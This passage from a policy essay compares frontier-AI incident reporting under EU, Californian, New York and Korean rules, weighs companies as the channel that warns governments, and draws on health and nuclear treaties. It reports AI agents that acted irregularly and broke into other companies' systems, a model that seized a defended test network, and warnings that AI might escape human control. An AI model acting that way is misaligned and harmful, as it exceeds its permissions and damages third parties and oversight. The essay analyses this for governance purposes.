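| The hacking test triggers no incident report | Provide a form for findings | No law requires the company to use it |
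| Cal OES may be unable to send its report to Brussels | Show that Brussels has its own copy | The limits on sharing still apply |

A shared case number might have prevented some of the confusion over whether OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident to the AI Office. If the Commission's spokesperson had given the number for "the incident report", reporters could have checked it against OpenAI's.

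Fixing the missing correction in New York requires a new rule as well as a new form. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that DFS's power to add reporting requirements extends to "post-critical safety incident information", so DFS could write the rule. Requiring developers to send each new version of a report to every earlier recipient would help New York more than adding fields to the form.

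A deadline sets only the latest time to file, so a company could remove the gap between deadlines on its own. In the example of the altered weights, it could send all four governments the same report by the first deadline, 09:00 on 2 March. It might hesitate to do the same with the hacking finding, because California's public-records exemption may not cover a courtesy copy about a test that harmed nobody. Another exemption might protect the copy, but the company's lawyers would want to confirm that before sending it.

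### A record for the hacking finding

The table below illustrates a minimal common record for the earlier example, in which the company discovers on 1 March 2027 that its new model can break into defended networks, and plans to launch the model on 12 April. No government has adopted such a record, and the details are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | US-COMPANY-2027-0014, the same in every version |
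| Version | 2, created on 31 March 2027 at 10:00 in San Francisco (17:00 UTC) |
| Changes since version 1 | Adds a second round of tests, in which the model succeeded more often |
| Type | Capability finding; no known harm |
| Model tested | Internal version, with the filters against misuse switched off |
| Finding | Took over a defended practice network in 7 of 10 attempts, without human help |
| Test conditions | The model's starting access, tools and computing time |
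| Still unknown | Whether the version for sale, with its filters on, can do the same |
| Measures so far | Only 12 engineers can use the model |
| Withheld | The steps of the attack, which the company holds |
| Sent to | AI Office, Cal OES, DFS and MSIT, all on 31 March |
| Legal status | AI Office: early copy, with the Model Report to follow by 12 April. Cal OES and DFS: part of the internal-use summary. MSIT: part of the Article 32 results, if the system meets the conditions |
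| Contact | One named person who answers questions from all four |

The reference number, the version time and the idea of marking what the company has withheld come from E2B. The field for changes follows FIRE, and the type of report roughly matches the OECD's "hazard". The list of recipients is the addition the four governments most need.

The entry for the model tested would show officials in Brussels and Sacramento that the company's two assessments were of different versions. Without that entry, the assessments might seem to contradict each other.

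The record would supplement the documents each law requires. The AI Office would still get its long Model Report, and the two states their summaries. Each document would carry the same reference number, so an official who later obtained two of them would know they concerned the same finding.

### Three risks of sharing one record

The company's lawyers might reduce the common record to the short statement that satisfies California and New York, which would leave Brussels and Seoul with less information. Governments could prevent this by keeping their present requirements and treating the common record as an addition. FIRE is similar, with a set of essential items and others that an authority may add. This safeguard is weaker for capability findings, because the laws require less detail about them. For those findings, the governments would have to agree on a minimum or accept whatever the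 company chose to write.

A common report could also make a leak more damaging. Suppose each of the four offices has a 2% chance of leaking a report in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or about 7.8%, whether the reports are separate or common. If all four offices held the same full report, a leak from any of them would expose everything, whereas with separate reports a leak from Sacramento would expose only a short statement.

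This is a good reason to keep the steps of an attack out of the shared record. The company can hold them and show them to officials who need them, as far as export rules allow. Even an entry noting that material was withheld carries some risk, because a thief who reads it learns that the company has something worth stealing. ICH similarly warns that its "masked" code can itself breach confidentiality by revealing that the information exists. For the hacking finding, the extra risk is probably small, because the company would have to publish a summary of the result at launch anyway.

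One mistake by the company could mislead all four governments. Suppose its engineers accidentally left an administrator's password on the practice network, and the model used it in most of its seven successes. Every government would overestimate the model's ability, and officials who compared their copies might take the agreement as confirmation. Four separate reports would probably repeat the mistake too, since they would all rely on the same test. With a shared number and a list of recipients, the company could at least correct all four copies on the same day.

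Separate reports do have one advantage here, because officials who ask different questions are more likely to come across the password than officials who all receive the same answers. The governments could keep that advantage if each asked the company its own questions and the company sent the replies to everyone on the list. If nobody asked about passwords, finding the mistake would take an independent test, and the AI Office, at least, can demand access to the model to run one.

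## Have companies become the channel by which states are warned?

In 2026, governments often first heard about a dangerous model from the company that built it. Anthropic briefed American and German officials on Mythos before the public knew of it, and the Commission says OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face break-in before announcing its own part. *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that in September the heads of three of the largest AI companies warned the UN Security Council that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control. A state that depends on such warnings needs more than occasional early notice.

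### Five tests for a warning channel

A government that can't observe a danger for itself needs a channel that will:

- reach every state at risk;
- deliver the warning while there is still time to act;
- carry facts that the recipient can check;
- keep working when a warning is costly or embarrassing;
- leave someone answerable if no warning comes.

The greatest weakness of developers' reports is that they reach so few countries. A model that can break into ordinary company networks threatens any country whose banks and hospitals run ordinary software. The four reporting laws cover the EU's 27 countries, South Korea and two American states. Even if we count the whole United States, that is 29 of the UN's 193 members, or 15%. The other 164, including Britain and Japan, depend on what a developer volunteers or another government passes on.

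Companies have not always warned governments promptly. Germany heard about Mythos weeks before the announcement. OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May, but the first known notice to any government came in July, after those agents had broken into another company.

Few recipients could check what they were told. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview itself, while the Dutch cyber agency had no technical details. The EU has the same problem, even though it has the strongest legal powers of the four governments. In a November open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups argued that the EU's most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

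Companies also gave warnings more slowly when doing so became inconvenient. OpenAI's leaders knew about the hijacked German wiki for weeks before they said anything in public, and AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

A developer that hides a reportable incident from the AI Office, Cal OES or (from January) New York risks a fine. If the incident falls outside the definition, as Cal OES decided the Hugging Face break-in did, the company is not accountable for withholding it. It owes no explanation to a government without a reporting law.

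### The case for relying on companies

Any warning about an unreleased model has to start with its developer, because nobody else has seen the test results. Each step between the developer and the government at risk adds delay. If the San Francisco company told the US government, which told an international body, which then told everyone else, and each step took two days, Kenya would hear on the sixth day, even though the company could have emailed every government on the first afternoon.

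The company also doesn't need rival states to agree on anything before warning them. If the American government warned China about a dangerous model, it would reveal something about what it knew and how it knew it, and officials in both capitals would look for a motive. A developer that describes its own test reveals only its own work. The Security Council briefing is a small example, since China's permanent seat meant its diplomats could hear the warning from American executives without any prior agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI.

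Companies may also be more willing than states to have software flaws repaired. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw may want to keep it secret and use it for spying. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to other companies so that they could repair their products, though it had commercial reasons to do so.

Finally, companies can expose one another. OpenAI came forward in July only after Hugging Face had published its account. A developer has good reason to disclose an incident if it expects the victim to do so.

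I find this argument persuasive for the first hours of an emergency, but it is much weaker for a danger that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### The case against

A company deciding whether to disclose an incident weighs the cost of admitting it against the risk that it comes out anyway. Suppose admitting it costs 10 units in investigations and lost customers, and being found out after staying silent costs 25. If the chance of discovery is *p*, silence costs 25*p* on average, so it is cheaper whenever *p* is below 0.4. The chance of discovery depends on what happened. A break-in at another company will probably come out because the victim has its own logs, while an alarming test result on the developer's own machines may stay secret unless an employee talks. Commercial pressure to report is therefore weakest for capability findings, which the incident rules also mostly leave out.

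Arnold and Llerena write that as long as most reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less, which discourages them from admitting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both contacted the Commission in July, and both now face possible investigations. Those investigations may well be justified, but a competitor could wrongly conclude from them that it is better not to report.

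The developer also decides first whether its duties apply, and a government that never receives a report has little chance to disagree.

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the Seoul summit of May 2024 agreed that, as appropriate, they would give trusted actors, including "their respective home governments", details too sensitive to publish. That passage specifically mentions no other governments. The US directive of June 2026 showed how much power a home government can have over a developer. A US company that now wanted to send Seoul or Berlin a working example of an attack would be wise to ask Washington first.

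A country can give itself a legal claim by passing a reporting law, as South Korea did. But the law's force against a foreign company depends on how much the company wants to stay in that country's market. OpenAI would be very reluctant to leave the EU, but probably much less reluctant to leave a country of five million people.

### What China and smaller countries hear

China gets no reports under the four laws. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing can't use market access as leverage either. Chinese officials could read what Anthropic and AISI published in April, but they were unlikely to get the model or a list of flaws, even though Chinese banks and hospitals run some of the same software as American ones.

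Chinese developers can be required to report to foreign regulators. The EU AI Act applies to a Chinese company that puts a large enough model on the European market, and releasing the model's weights for free doesn't remove the duties for systemic risk. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has filed an incident report with the AI Office. When the Commission first listed the Code of Practice's signatories in August 2025, none was Chinese.

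Chinese developers mostly provide foreigners with the models themselves. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so AISI or a university in Nairobi can download one and test it without asking permission. This testing provides better evidence than a company's summary. But it can't begin until release day, when attackers can download the model too, and it doesn't show what happened during the developer's internal testing.

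Some Chinese developers have also joined international appeals. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, among the supporters of its call for an international agreement on unacceptable AI risks. His company, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. For Z.ai, the "home government" in those commitments is China's.

Smaller countries may lack the staff to use even what companies publish. *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, a United Nations roundtable note, describes expertise in this area as unevenly developed across the world. A ministry with two cybersecurity specialists could read in April that Mythos was good at finding flaws, but would still need someone to tell it which of its own systems to repair first.

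Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a way to depend less on developers. On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders that Norway and Finland hosted, he noted that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. Businesses and governments that use the models also see failures and near misses, but existing rules may not require anyone to report them. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he suggested that interested countries agree on common incident categories and test a secure way to exchange reports.

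Such a pilot could receive user reports about a model that misbehaved in a Singapore hospital, but not about one that had never left a laboratory in San Francisco.

### What two treaties add

States already have treaties for warning one another about epidemics and nuclear accidents. These treaties put duties on governments but differ in how they treat information from other sources.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. The drafters expected some governments to keep quiet, so Article 9 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) lets WHO consider reports from other sources, which could include doctors, journalists or laboratories. WHO assesses such a report and, before acting on it, tries to verify it with the state where the event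 is supposedly happening. It can keep the source confidential only with good reason.

Under Article 10 of the International Health Regulations, a state that WHO asks about a possible health event has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever public health information it has. WHO offers to help assess the event. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

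An equivalent for AI would have been useful in September, when OpenAI and outside researchers disagreed about what its agents had done to RubyGems. An international body could have put the researchers' account to the US government and asked for an answer within a day. American officials could have demanded OpenAI's logs to get that answer, though reading them might have taken longer than a day.

The nuclear treaty followed the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation before the Soviet government had said anything in public. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* counts 136 parties.

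The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text from BNRA, the Bulgarian nuclear regulator) covers accidents at facilities belonging to a state or to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". If a private power company has an accident, its government must therefore send the warning. The state must "forthwith notify" countries that "are or may be physically affected". It must also give them details, including the suspected cause and how the release may develop, and answer their requests for more information as far as it reasonably can.

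If a similar rule had applied to AI in July 2026, the US government would have had to warn other governments about OpenAI's agents once it knew of them, even if the incident fell below California's threshold. It would also have had a strong reason to make OpenAI report quickly, since its own compliance would have depended on what the company disclosed.

| Test | Developers' reports | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
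|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Governments with a reporting law, and others the company chooses | WHO, which can inform other states | States that may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Time | Fixed deadlines for some incidents, few for findings | 24 hours to notify, and 24 hours to answer WHO | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Checking | The AI Office can demand access to a model; most governments can't | WHO asks the state to verify | Affected states can ask for more information |
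| Inconvenient news | Depends on the company's reading of the law | WHO can start from unofficial reports | Neighbours may detect the radiation themselves |
| Silence | The company may face a fine where a law applies | The state has broken an international obligation | The state has, even if a private company ran the reactor |

The treaties have sometimes worked less well in practice than their terms suggest. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China's government about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and the government supplied information on 3 January, not within 24 hours. Neither treaty has a system of fines, and states can opt out of changes. The United States, home to most of the largest AI developers, rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations.

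The nuclear convention's definition of who is at risk also doesn't fit a hacking model. Radiation moves with wind and water, so a government can estimate which neighbours to call. If a model attacks common software, the government would have to call nearly every country.

The hacking finding fits the health regulations somewhat better than the nuclear convention. The regulations define an event to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, even if nobody is ill yet. The nuclear convention applies only when there has been an accident, although a release of radiation need only be likely, so a weakness that engineers find in a reactor's design would ordinarily fall outside it. Governments discuss such weaknesses in the separate peer reviews of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

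If the duty to warn falls on the state, a government may suppress a warning that a company would have published. The US government, for example, had obvious reasons not to tell other countries about the flaws that Mythos found in its classified systems. The health regulations partly address this problem by allowing reports from unofficial sources. An AI treaty could likewise let an international body use developers' reports while it waits for the government to answer.

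### When a warning is also intelligence

Since 1 September 2021, suppliers of hardware and software in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Officials can use these reports to warn other companies and to make sure that suppliers repair the flaws, but they can also use them to break into computers elsewhere that still have the flaws.

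Suppose a supplier discovers a security flaw at 09:00 on Monday 1 March and needs 30 days, until 31 March, to release a fix. It must tell the ministry by 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March. For 28 days, the Chinese government knows of a flaw that most of the product's users can't yet fix.

There is some evidence that Chinese agencies have used this advantage. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China-based groups were using more previously unknown flaws in their attacks, and that the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports could pass from the ministry's database to organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Neither account shows that a particular report led to a particular attack, but outsiders would be unlikely to see such a link.

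The rule also forbids Chinese developers from disclosing unpublished vulnerabilities to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. If a Chinese model found flaws in a hundred American and European products, its developer could tell each supplier about the flaw in its product, but couldn't send the list to Germany's cyber agency. Companies have reason to take the ministry seriously. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after one of the company's engineers reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the American foundation behind the software and the company did not promptly tell the ministry.

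Other governments face the same temptation. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws its agencies find or keep them for intelligence work. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would give government agencies a store of unrepaired flaws that they might misuse or others might steal. The EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, whereas China's rule also covers flaws that nobody has used.

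It is hard for an AI report to pass both the test of reach and the test of checkable facts, because a list of flaws that is easy to check is also very useful to an attacker. A general warning that the model hacks well is safe to send to 193 governments, but most of them can do little with it. A developer could send the general warning to every government, let a few trusted institutes test the model, and report each flaw only to the supplier that can repair it. Anthropic did something close to this in April. The weak point is the choice of trusted institutes, which Anthropic made largely by itself until the US government intervened.

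### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society organisations. Macron announced that everyone had made commitments, including one to share alerts better after serious incidents.

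The text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, is more cautious. Its third commitment begins by saying that policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But the sentence that explains how begins "We recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements", with the aim of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about them. The signatories also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline and name no office to receive an alert.

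The range of events is wider than in any of the state laws, covering "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". The Hugging Face break-in would clearly count. The San Francisco hacking test probably would too, since an ability to break into defended networks is a signal of possible harm. The text doesn't specify whether information would pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies.

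The wording is firmer elsewhere. Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", though the text doesn't specify to whom or when. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help countries that get no private briefings. Policymakers commit to offering secure channels for whistleblowers.

The governments' published versions differ slightly. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The lists of signatories also differ. By 10 November, the Dutch list had gained Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and, without explanation, no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

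According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. South Korea and the European Commission are not on either list. So none of the four governments whose reporting laws matter most here has signed, but two of the developers most likely to owe them reports have.

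CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair when it comes to alerts. If OpenAI discovered another break-in and told only the Commission, Canada could complain that the company had ignored the spirit of the declaration, but it couldn't cite a sentence the company had broken. CeSIA was also one of the three groups behind the November open letter, which asked the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI.

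### Does company reporting lead to a treaty?

Supporters of a treaty often want to build it on commitments companies have already made. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes an international agreement that would "build upon and enforce" existing frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments. Wong's proposal in Singapore similarly starts with a small pilot to find the practical problems before countries consider anything wider. On this view, every report to Brussels or Sacramento helps officials learn which categories work, and a treaty can later adopt them.

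*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders signed in September, calls for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could verify claims and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Unless the institution tested every model itself, it would have to learn from developers when a model had crossed a threshold, so their reporting habits would matter from the start.

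The opposing argument is that governments with good access to companies have little reason to want a treaty. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models. Under a treaty like the nuclear convention, the US would have to warn others about what it learned, and would gain little that it doesn't already get. Companies can also point to their voluntary reports when a legislator proposes something stricter. The countries that are warned last would gain most from a treaty, but they have the least influence over its terms.

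The G7's experience gives this argument some support. Its Hiroshima AI Process includes a voluntary framework for companies to report how they manage risk. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at that year's summit didn't mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU is still pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said working with the new US Congress offers a chance to discuss one.

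Nuclear history supports both sides. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents across borders in January 1985, but no treaty followed for more than a year. After Chernobyl, government experts used the guidelines as a starting point and drafted the convention in about four weeks. The guidelines sped up the drafting, but governments wanted an agreement only after the accident. Similarly, governments completed a long-planned revision of the health regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS.

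If AI follows the same course, company reports will give negotiators definitions and forms to start from, and a serious enough failure to warn will give governments a reason to use them. The Hugging Face break-in led to declarations but not a treaty, perhaps because nobody was hurt and the companies told the public within days.
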